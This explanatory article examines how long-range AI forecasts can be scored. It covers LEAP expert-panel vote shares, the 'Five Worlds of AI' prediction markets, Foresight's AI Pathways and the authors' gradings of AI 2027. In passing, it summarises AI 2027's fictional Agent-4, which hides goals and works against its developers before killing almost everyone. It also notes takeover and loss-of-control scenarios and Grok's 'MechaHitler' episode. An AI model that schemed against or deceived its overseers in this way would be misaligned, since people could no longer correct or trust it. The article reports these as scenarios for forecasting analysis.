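| Chance that most panelists choose rapid | 23% | 0% |
| Chance that 20% to 30% of panelists choose rapid | 0% | 100% |

Anna's answer happens to equal her probability of rapid progress, while Ben considers a rapid verdict impossible. A reader who sees only their answers cannot tell their beliefs apart. Bouchard compared this with an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

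Even Anna's best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the Institute penalises the squared error, she does best by reporting her average, 23%. If it penalises the absolute error, she does best by reporting 0%, because she considers that result more likely than not. According to titotal, the Institute uses the squared error, but few people would work out the best strategy in the middle of a long survey.

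Forecasters may also expect the panel to misjudge which scenario occurred. In an example from titotal, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens, and a 20% chance of reporting it if it doesn't. The chance that the panel reports rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. A reader would need to know how accurate the forecaster expects the panel to be to recover the original 23% from that figure.

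Respondents could therefore have been estimating the chance of rapid progress, the chance that the panel will call progress rapid, or the share of panelists who will do so. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted misreading the question. Murphy and colleagues had discarded another question, about AI in classrooms, because respondents interpreted it in opposite ways. The 23% probably combines answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

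The Institute's researchers defended asking people to predict how the panel would vote. If they asked only whether progress would be rapid, people could still disagree in 2030 about whether it had been, and nobody could score the forecasts. A vote gives a definite result, so the researchers can reward those who predicted it well. Ezra Karger, a coauthor of the report, gave the example of a stubborn panelist called Bob who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is uninformative, but his forecast of his colleagues' votes may still be useful.

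This is a good argument for including a question about the panel. However, as titotal pointed out, someone who expects rapid progress and someone who thinks the panel votes at random could give the same answer. titotal proposed asking each respondent for their own probability of each scenario, then for the probability that the panel will choose it most often. The Institute could score the second answer, and the first would show readers what the experts believe.

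By 2 December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report and the announcement, which now give the average expert's view of how many panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it does not show which question respondents thought they were answering. Karger objected that the error made little difference to the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the results.

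### Scoring the vote in 2030

In December 2030 the Institute plans to ask the panel, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" A grader can then score a forecast by adding up the squared differences between the predicted and actual vote shares. If 10% choose slow, 60% moderate and 30% rapid, the experts' average forecast of 28%, 49% and 23% would score 0.18² + 0.11² + 0.07², or about 0.05. A forecast of one third for each would score about 0.13.

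This is the half-credit rule for mixed outcomes, with the panel's vote determining the split. The 0.05 should therefore be compared with that 0.13, not with ordinary Brier scores.

Such a score measures how well someone predicted the panel's opinion, but not the quality of their probabilities, because Anna and Ben receive the same score whatever happens. If 23% of panelists choose rapid, both score perfectly on that scenario, although Anna had ruled out that split. If every panelist chooses rapid, both score badly, although Anna had given that outcome a 23% chance and Ben had given it none.

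It also does not show whether the panel judged AI correctly. Panelists who share a blind spot can predict one another's votes very well. In an earlier tournament run by the Institute, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. If the panel misjudges the present, forecasters who predicted its mistake could still score well. The Institute plans to encourage honest votes with payments that depend on how each answer compares with other people's, but it had not chosen a method when it published the report.

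It is also unclear who will vote. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAP as a three-year panel, so unless the Institute extends it, it will end more than two years before the vote. In that case, or if the membership changes significantly, the rules require a new panel of 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry employees and 35% policy experts. The panel in the November 2025 report had only 22% computer scientists and twice the required share of economists. The difference in makeup probably matters little, since the groups gave significantly different forecasts in only 8% of comparisons.

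### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

In its May and June 2026 survey, the Institute also asked panelists to forecast other events, assuming that either the slow or the rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030 comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

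| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% is the estimated risk if progress is rapid, and it does not measure how likely rapid progress is. Multiplying each scenario's estimate by that scenario's probability and adding the results gives the overall risk. A vote share cannot be used as the missing probability. Each percentage point of probability that moves from the slow scenario to the rapid one adds 0.08 percentage points to the overall risk by 2100.

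Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability that an expert panel would choose each of the same three scenarios as the best match. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate scenario 47.4% and the rapid scenario 14.0%. The public gave the rapid scenario 18.1%, while the LEAP public had predicted a 26% vote share for it.

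The gap is in the expected direction. An unlikely scenario's expected vote share tends to exceed its chance of winning, because a few panelists will probably choose rapid even if most choose moderate. But the two surveys had different respondents and took place months apart, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

The researchers also asked for economic forecasts under each scenario. The median economist expected American output to grow by 2.0% a year from 2025 to 2029 if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. The median unconditional forecast was 2.5%. Conditional forecasts help show whether economists disagree about growth because they expect different AI progress or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Karger and colleagues found that the second explanation accounted for most of the disagreement about the long run.

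If the Institute lets the 2030 vote decide which scenario occurred, a grader can score only the growth forecasts conditional on that scenario and must annul those for the other two. The resolution rate for these conditional forecasts therefore cannot exceed one in three. The published catastrophe estimates cover only slow and rapid progress, so a grader would have to annul both if the panel chooses moderate progress, as the experts' own forecasts suggest it will.

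Choosing a winning scenario from the panel's votes also requires a rule. If the votes split 40% slow, 35% moderate and 25% rapid, slow would have the most votes even though 60% of the panel chose another scenario. The vote-share forecast can be scored without a winner, but a winner is needed to score every conditional forecast.

Some of the most striking results compare scenarios, and even a perfect rule could not score them, because only one scenario can occur and nobody will observe the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes from the catastrophe estimates that rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold compared with slow progress. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a forecast American life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

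Rare events are also hard to score. Suppose progress is rapid and no catastrophe occurs by 2030. Under the short Brier formula, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 5% scores 0.0025. The more optimistic forecaster gets the better score, but one uneventful period is very weak evidence about which forecast was closer to the true probability.

| Audit question | Vote shares | Conditional forecasts |
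|---|---|---|
| Exclusive? | Yes, each panelist picks one scenario | Yes, if the vote has one winner |
| Exhaustive? | Yes, through "best matching" | Only if they cover all three scenarios |
| Date and resolver fixed? | December 2030, by the panel or a replacement | The scenario vote, then a date for each outcome |
| Probabilities? | No | Yes for catastrophes, medians for growth |
| Resolution rate | Undefined until 2030 | Undefined, and at most one in three |

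### What the panel changed in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when they expected the rapid scenario to arrive. Its summary of the results, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives no figure for their answers, but it does report how they rated AI's likely impact by 2040. On the rating scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who had also answered this question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

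That change is hard to grade because the Institute called the impact question inherently subjective and said from the start that it would not resolve it. Its question about AGI is easier to grade. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and sees a 25% chance of it by 2039. The panel again decides the outcome, but this time the answer is a probability, so a grader could score it with the ordinary Brier formula.

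One question in the same survey can be scored without a panel. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, METR's highest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

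## "Five Worlds of AI" on Metaculus and Manifold

The LEAP scenarios describe what AI will be able to do in 2030. *Five Worlds of AI*, published in April 2023 by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, describes more broadly how AI might turn out for humanity. They gave no probabilities, but forecasters on Metaculus and traders on Manifold have since supplied some.

### The worlds and the questions that separate them

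Aaronson and Barak borrowed their format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds for complexity theory and cryptography. Their own five are:

- **AI-Fizzle.** AI runs out of steam fairly soon. It still matters, but it disappoints expectations, as nuclear power did.
- **Futurama.** AI brings a revolution comparable to the industrial one. It does much of the work of human experts cheaply, but people still use it as a tool, and on the whole it does a lot of good.
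- **AI-Dystopia.** The technology is similar, but it expands surveillance, destroys jobs and enriches a tiny elite. People also lose the ability to resist oppression by refusing orders.
- **Singularia.** AI systems improve themselves without human data or hardware, and treat people as benevolent gods would.
- **Paperclipalypse.** Equally powerful systems cause human extinction, out of hostility or indifference. The name refers to an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

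A flowchart in the post sorts these outcomes with yes-or-no questions, roughly as follows.

| World | Does AI fizzle? | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | Is the result good for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | – | – |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | No |
| Singularia | No | No | Yes |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | No |

The worlds would be exclusive and exhaustive if every question had a definite answer. The question in the last column is the obvious exception. Aaronson and Barak accept that some people could call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. When a commenter, John Preskill, asked where a world of cyborgs would go, Aaronson replied that it depended on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither.

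Aaronson and Barak warned that they had concentrated on extreme cases, and that the future could be a mixture of their worlds, fit none of them, or move from one to another over time. Impagliazzo's worlds, by contrast, each correspond to a mathematical conjecture, so exactly one of them has always been the real one, even if nobody knows which.

Barak has since written a new list of bad outcomes, in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He says they are not mutually exclusive. Four have a main cause: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI, a few people seizing power, and a global shift towards authoritarian countries. The fifth, "hot mess", is a catch-all for disasters with many smaller causes, and Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be of this kind. A catch-all covers outcomes that the other scenarios miss, but here the scenario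 Barak considers most likely would also be the hardest for a grader to recognise.

His example of a hot mess begins with job losses and a terrorist attack that uses AI. The American government restricts new models, the United States and China race in secret, and one of them strikes first. This is hard to place in the 2023 set because it is clearly a disaster, but the AI neither props up an oppressive elite nor wipes out humanity on its own. A Manifold trader raised a similar case, asking whether a world war that stopped AI development would count as AI-Fizzle.

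### Three sets of rules

Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) opened on 22 January 2024, closes on 30 December 2049 and should resolve on 1 January 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) reproduces the five options, which Metaculus took almost word for word from the opening paragraphs of the descriptions in "Five Worlds of AI".

Metaculus's shortened description of Futurama omits the statement that AI will have a large positive impact on humanity, so it also fits a world in which powerful tools do about as much harm as good. The text of AI-Fizzle compares AI with "current expectations", which could mean those of 2023 or 2049.

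Other parts of the text can come true without settling which scenario is right. In Futurama, AI "can prove hard theorems", and Barak notes that an OpenAI model has refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. This is some evidence against AI-Fizzle, but it doesn't help distinguish Futurama from AI-Dystopia, because the two share their technical assumptions.

Manifold, which uses a play currency called mana, has a market titled *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* with the same shortened descriptions. Its one-sentence rule for choosing between the worlds is that the market "resolves based on the opinions of Manifold moderators in 2150". Its author adds that 2050 may be too early to judge correctly, and that both dates are too late for anyone who bets for profit.

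A user called tailcalled runs the other market, Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*, which also resolves in 2150. It links to the post and defines each world in a single line. For example, AI-Fizzle means that AI "doesn't have a huge impact". The rules are as follows:

- tailcalled will try to resolve the market, but calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market".
- The market price will serve as a "Schelling point", meaning an answer that people settle on without consulting one another because it stands out. tailcalled may depart from the price if it looks mistaken or manipulated.
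- If no world applies, the market resolves to the closest one.
- In an edge case, it "may resolve to a PROB mixture", which pays out several options in part.

The last two rules address most of Aaronson and Barak's warning, so this market is the better designed of the two in that respect. The Schelling point is a bigger problem. A trader who expects tailcalled to follow the price can ignore AI and predict only what the price will be when the market ends. Opinion also counts for more here than Metaculus intends for its own questions. Its *FAQ* distinguishes them from polls because they can be resolved objectively, a standard the five worlds can hardly meet.

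### How far the probabilities differ

The table compares figures from the first four months of 2025, when 220 people had forecast on Metaculus and the two Manifold markets had 73 and 51 traders.

| World | Metaculus, early 2025 | Manifold, moderators decide, April 2025 | Manifold, tailcalled decides, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 12% | 10% | 20% |
| Futurama | 27% | 30% | 22% |
| AI-Dystopia | 23% | 10% | 9% |
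| Singularia | 20% | 43% | 33% |
| Paperclipalypse | 18% | 7% | 16% |

The flowchart's branches show that the groups mainly disagree about whether very powerful AI would be good for people. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38% chance that civilisation would not recognisably continue, compared with 50% and 49% in the markets, and the extra century could explain that gap. But if civilisation does not recognisably continue, the Metaculus figures imply a 52% chance of Singularia, while the moderators' market implies 86%.

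The extra century cannot explain the figures for Paperclipalypse. Extinction is permanent, so anyone who gives it 18% by 2050 should give it at least 18% by 2150, but the moderators' market had it at 7%. Timing and rules also cannot explain much of the difference between the two Manifold markets, which have nearly the same options and the same end date. At a later point they stood at 7% and 30% for Paperclipalypse.

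Thin trading is a more likely cause. The prices in tailcalled's market have swung widely.

| World | Manifold, September 2024, 44 traders | January 2025, 51 traders | Manifold, later, 55 traders | Later still, 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 5% | 20% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama | 18% | 22% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 31% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Singularia | 23% | 33% | 34% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 22% | 16% | 9% | 30% |

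Between January 2025 and the next set of prices, AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7%, while total trading rose by only 351 mana. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, so one person could change the price that is supposed to guide the verdict. The moderators' market has been steadier, though a single bet of 2,000 mana made up about a fifth of its trading. Metaculus combines forecasts instead of letting the latest trade set a price, and its figure for each world moved by less than two percentage points as ten more people took part.

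The format of the question probably matters too. In January 2024, a week after the Metaculus question opened, Paperclipalypse was at 11%, while human extinction from any cause by 2100 was at 1.5% on another Metaculus question. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, guessed that different people were answering the two questions.

The gap has lasted. On Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) drew 142 forecasters, who put the chance at 2% in October 2025. A related question, on whether AI will cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100, also stood at 2%, although it covers every case in which AI kills everyone by 2050. Alexander's explanation may be right, but a list of five options also nudges people towards giving each about 20%, and all five Metaculus figures lie between 12% and 27%.

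### Betting on extinction

Suppose a trader is 90% sure of Paperclipalypse and buys shares at 7 mana each that pay 100 if it happens. The expected profit on paper is 83 mana per share, but holding the shares to the end can only lose mana, however confident the trader is. If Paperclipalypse happens, no one will be left to resolve the market or spend the winnings, and if it doesn't, the trader loses the 7 mana.

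Someone can still profit by buying at 7 and selling at 20 to a more worried trader. When one user asked why anyone would bet on an option, another answered that its perceived probability might rise. A trader who bets for this reason is forecasting other traders' fears, and can profit even if they are wrong about AI.

This should push the price of extinction down, but only weakly, because betting against it pays so little. In tailcalled's market at 30%, a bet against Paperclipalypse costs 70 mana and pays 100 in 2150, a return of about 0.3% a year. One trader pointed out that the two markets were duplicates "if anyone cares about arbitrage in 120 years", and evidently few people do. The price is therefore neither a good estimate of the risk nor reliably too low.

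Metaculus forecasters risk no money, but the same problem affects their scores, because points can be awarded only if extinction has not happened. A forecaster who wanted only points would give Paperclipalypse 0% and divide its 18% among the other four worlds in proportion to their probabilities. That would improve the logarithmic score by 0.20 whichever of the four came true. The 18% suggests that most forecasters don't do this, so the figure depends on their honesty rather than on the scoring.

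One remedy is to make the condition explicit. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves as not applicable if humanity is extinct, so traders know they are betting only on futures with survivors. A dystopia could corrupt the resolution in a different way. One trader in tailcalled's market joked that an AI dystopia would force the market to resolve as Singularia.

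### A verdict in 2050 or 2150

Forecasters usually improve by finding out that they were wrong, but those who answered the Metaculus question when it opened will wait 26 years to find out. Metaculus will calculate one of its scores from the forecasts standing on 25 January 2024, three days after the question opened. The Manifold market, which tailcalled opened, resolves in 2150, when anyone who was an adult at its opening would be more than 140 years old.

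The score could depend on a judgement call by the moderators. If they choose Futurama in 2150, the April 2025 prices in the Manifold market get a Brier score of 0.70, which is better than the 0.80 for giving each of the five worlds equal probability. If they judge the same future to be AI-Dystopia, the prices score 1.10. The Metaculus forecasts would score 0.67 and 0.75 in these two cases. Those scores are closer together mostly because the Metaculus forecasters split their probability more evenly between the two worlds.

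The two questions can also resolve differently, both correctly, because their dates differ. The world could be Futurama in 2050 and something much worse by 2150, as Aaronson and Barak warned. Forecasters who did well on one question would then do badly on the other.

### AI Pathways

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, took a more practical approach with two scenarios for 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts. In Tool AI, powerful systems with little autonomy assist people and deliver many of the benefits expected from AGI. In d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups develop technology from the bottom up and prioritise defence. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes the scenarios as "not predictions or endorsements". They are not mutually exclusive,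 since a decentralised world could also rely on tools, and they are far from exhaustive, since both are mostly hopeful.

Foresight and Metaculus wrote forecasting questions about key milestones in each scenario, rather than asking which scenario would come true. Each milestone can resolve separately, which avoids the argument over mixtures. According to Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, the questions stay open for forecasts until 2030, so they leave the scenarios' last five years largely untested. The project page gives no tally of outcomes. If a milestone was likely anyway, reaching it would be weak evidence for its scenario.

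The accompanying $5,000 prize went to the eight people who wrote the best comments on the questions. The contest ended in November 2025, years before most forecasts could be scored. Paying for comments avoids the wait and may produce useful arguments, but it does not reward accuracy.

| Audit question | Metaculus | Manifold, moderators | Manifold, tailcalled | AI Pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive? | Only if the resolver picks one | Only if the moderators pick one | No, a mixture is possible | No |
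| Exhaustive? | No "something else" option | No "something else" option | Yes, through rounding | No |
| Date and resolver fixed? | 2050, Metaculus | 2150, moderators' opinion | 2150, tailcalled, guided by price | 2030 for the questions, Metaculus |
| Probabilities? | Yes | Yes, as prices | Yes, as prices | For milestones only |
| Resolution rate | Undefined until 2050 | Undefined until 2150 | Undefined until 2150 | No tally on the project page |

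## AI 2027, graded by its authors and by others

Most of the forecasts covered so far can't be judged before 2030. Parts of *AI 2027* could be checked within months of its publication in April 2025, because it tells its story month by month and attaches numbers to much of it. Its authors have since graded it twice, and several outsiders have also tried.

### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that stands in for the leading American AI developer. In 2025 AI agents are impressive but unreliable. In early 2026 they speed up OpenBrain's research on algorithms by 50%. In mid-2026 China starts to merge its companies' AI research, and in February 2027 it steals OpenBrain's best model. By March 2027 AI writes code better than any of OpenBrain's engineers, and by December it far outperforms the best humans at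 every cognitive task.

That autumn, researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials decides whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee decides to continue, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans remain in control.

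The team first wrote the race ending, which they considered the most plausible continuation, and then added a more hopeful one. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. They had also tried to write a good ending in which humanity took much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but couldn't make one realistic, so the slowdown ending relies on luck. The two endings are mutually exclusive, since the committee cannot both race and slow down, but they leave out many other possible outcomes.

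Many of the intermediate claims in AI 2027 are numerical, often in footnotes. It forecasts that agents in mid-2025 will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and 65% on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer tasks. Other claims are made in words, such as the claim that agents "struggle to get widespread usage". The footnote to that claim gives the OSWorld forecast, which concerns how well agents work, not how many people use them. If agents had scored 65% and become hugely popular, the claim would have been wrong even though the forecast was right. The claims that matter most to the ending, about Agent-4's goals and whether it is hiding them, have no numbers.

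### Which probabilities did the authors give?

AI 2027 gives no probability for its storyline as a whole. Lifland told AXRP that the authors wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They wrote what they thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. He recalled giving the particular goals that the AI develops a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also said many of the authors were close to 50% on whether misaligned AI would kill everyone. If those two judgements are roughly independent, the race ending's combination of goals and extinction has a 5% to 10% chance even if AI does turn against people.

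*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the storyline, does attach proper probabilities to one event, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The estimates are below. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed the last row.

| Forecaster | Median year | 80% interval |
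|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The storyline's date of March 2027 is earlier than all three medians. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains, in a note added to the web version, that 2027 was its authors' most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, since someone who gives 20% to 2027 and 8% to each of the next ten years has 2027 as the most likely year and 2031 as the median.

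The title *AI 2027* is a poor guide to what its authors believed. Lifland thinks it led many readers to focus on the year, and some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects to what it considers substantial errors in articles by *The Guardian* and others about its later forecasts.

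The probabilities are also hard to score. An arrival in any year from 2027 to 2040 would fall inside all three intervals, so a single outcome will be little help in judging who was right. Outsiders could not easily check any part of the definition, which requires 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast, on 5% of the company's computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, so a strict scorer might have to void the forecast if one occurs.

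The model behind the estimates had errors too. In May 2025 Lifland revised it in response to feedback, moving the medians of its two versions from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The team later found a bug that had shifted one median by about nine months. titotal, who also criticised the LEAP survey, wrote the best-known critique of the model. Lifland accepted some of the points but thought titotal too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

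### Why more detail makes a story less likely

If claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is 35% for ten claims, 12% for twenty, and 0.4% for 53, the number that one outsider extracted from *AI 2027*. Adding a detail to a scenario cannot make the whole scenario more likely.

Some of the claims in *AI 2027* tend to succeed or fail together, since better training methods would raise benchmark scores, revenue and valuations, so independence is only a convenient assumption. If ten claims are each 90% likely, the probability that all ten come true can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if the claims always succeed or fail together, and 0% if their failures never overlap, because the ten 10% chances of failure then add up to 100% and one claim is certain to fail. For a storyline driven by one underlying trend, the probability is probably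 above the 35% that independence implies, but working out how far above requires estimating how the claims depend on one another.

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out surprises. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a scenario written this way never includes it. But the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A realistic scenario therefore needs some surprises, even though any particular one will probably be wrong. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* had too few.

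If *AI 2027* is treated as a single forecast, it was false by the summer of 2025, when the best SWE-bench Verified score was 74.5%, lower than it predicted. That verdict is correct but almost useless, because it would be the same if every other claim had come true.

### How the pace multiplier works

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gives each numerical prediction in the group's own scenario a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario described. A multiplier of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long.

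OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 was published on 3 April 2025. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June, 59 to 88 days later. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, 181 to 211 days after publication. Dividing the story's time by the real time gives a pace between 28% and 49% of the story's, depending on the exact days. The authors' figure was 44%.

The result depends on the grader's cutoff date. A private company's valuation usually changes only when it sells shares, so it stays flat for months and then jumps. If OpenAI's valuation had still been $500 billion on 31 December, a grader using that cutoff would have found a pace of 22% to 32%. By spring 2026, in comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland judged valuations to be about on trend again.

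That judgement depended on how another claim was read. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that "over the course of 2025" revenues triple and OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion. Lifland dated the prediction to April 2026, though a reader could take the deadline to be December 2025. A commenter objected that OpenAI's official valuation was only $852 billion, and Lifland replied that he trusted private trading more, where prices had passed $1 trillion. The claim would have failed with the December deadline or the official valuation.

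### From 15 predictions to one number

AI 2027's authors graded 15 numerical predictions for 2025 and reported that the world was moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged the predictions within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative about the pace of AI progress than direct measures of what AI can do.

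The average depends on whether each prediction or each category counts equally. In a hypothetical set of 15 predictions, suppose progress on seven about computing power runs at 95% of the predicted pace, while the other eight, split evenly among four other categories, average 57.5%. The mean is 75% if each prediction counts equally and 65% if each category does.

The choice moves the dates considerably. AI 2027 puts full automation of coding about 21 months after its publication and superintelligence about 32 months after. Dividing those periods by the pace gives new dates.

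| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest category average) | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 66% (highest category average) | November 2027 | April 2029 |
| 75% (mean of single predictions) | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 84% (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The authors did the same calculation at 65% and got a range of late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff, so they then moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

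They seem right to prefer category averages, since seven predictions about data centres and chips largely amount to one prediction about investment. They chose the rule after publishing the forecasts, but it made their own record look worse, which is some evidence that they were not trying to flatter themselves.

### Which of the main items have a clear verdict?

| Claim for 2025 | Storyline | What happened | Pace | Verdict |
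|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Well behind | False |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead | True |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October | 44% | False |
| Research speed-up from AI | A rise over the year | Roughly the level assumed at the start | 17% | Unclear |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | Between the two curves | 104% or 66% | Unclear |

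The best score on SWE-bench Verified started at 72% and rose by only 2.5 of the 13 points that *AI 2027* expected. Even at the end of the year it was 81%, still short of the forecast. Respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 were also too optimistic about this benchmark, expecting 88% by December. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, and *AI 2027* was more accurate on revenue.

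The time horizon forecast is harder to grade. The original storyline's graph showed a curve that the authors had generated wrongly, and in December 2025 they replaced it with one their model had actually produced. Progress was at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the new curve, but 66% against the old one. The authors lead with the higher figure on the grounds that the old curve was an error. However, readers in April 2025 could only see the old curve, and forecasters can always improve their score if they may correct a forecast after the results arrive. The 66% is therefore the fairer grade for the storyline, though the 104% is useful for judging the model.

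The same difficulty is about to recur. On a trajectory that matches the story, the April 2025 model predicts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) at the end of 2026. The authors' newer model predicts about a working year, roughly 17 times as long. METR's highest published figure, 27 hours at a 50% success rate, is well below both.

The research speed-up is the hardest item to judge because nobody can observe it directly. In METR's controlled trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. Anthropic's technical staff, surveyed later, gave a median estimate of 2x for the speed-up in their own coding. AI 2027 came out before METR's trial, and its authors now think they overestimated the speed-up that AI was already providing in April 2025.

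In an invented example, a storyline has AI speeding up research by 20% at the start and 50% a year later. Better evidence then shows that the true figures were 0% and 25%. The speed-up grew by 25 points instead of the predicted 30, which is 83% of the predicted pace. Measured from the storyline's starting point of 20%, it grew by only 5 points, or 17% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts first took the authors' grade of 17% to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of the prediction, and corrected its post after Kokotajlo and Lifland explained. Kokotajlo thinks the grade is too harsh. But the mistaken starting point was part of the forecast, so the low grade is fair as long as readers know where it comes from.

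Three of these five items have a clear verdict, a resolution rate of 60%. On computing power, the authors were mostly satisfied with the pace but very unsure about the largest training run. Their best guess was that no company had greatly exceeded the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but companies seldom publish such figures.

The AI Futures Project's verdicts on the story's sentences are mostly impressions, such as "fairly accurate" or "broadly accurate", and it concludes that most of the sentences are on pace. Some verdicts are clearer. AI 2027 placed the leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and the project now puts the lead at zero to two months. The story also had people giving agents instructions through Slack or Teams, which few did. For the claim that extreme incidents with chatbots would stop, the project lists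 a possible counterexample from 2025, in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the story excludes behaviour that users deliberately provoked, but users had only partly provoked Grok, so the project left the question open.

They also admit that some passages in AI 2027 were too easy to get right. Their account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true in April 2025, so counting it as a hit would reward them for describing the present. One reader gave their prediction that companies update models "frequently" a B or B minus, objecting that they hadn't defined the word.

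### The second grading, in August 2026

The AI Futures Project graded the storyline again in August 2026 and put the pace at 70% to 90%, with a central figure of 75%. It calculated that at 75%, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

The rise from 65% to 75% of the predicted pace does not show how much progress sped up, because the authors also changed which predictions they scored and how. Revenue did pull ahead of the scenario, and valuations caught up. But the authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included their clearest miss, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. They also split the research speed-up into separate estimates for public and internal models, and left out the computing budget of China's leading company for lack of data. These changes could have moved the average in either direction.

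Estimates of the research speed-up still depend on judgement. METR's newer study found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April. Kokotajlo weighed both results and another researcher's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, then settled on 2x for coding.

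AI 2027's biggest numerical miss was on public attention to AI. The survey its authors chose as a measure showed no increase, but they think AI is plainly more prominent than a year earlier and wonder whether they picked the wrong measure. They may have, but a forecaster who keeps only the measures that behave as expected will have a good record even if the forecasts were wrong.

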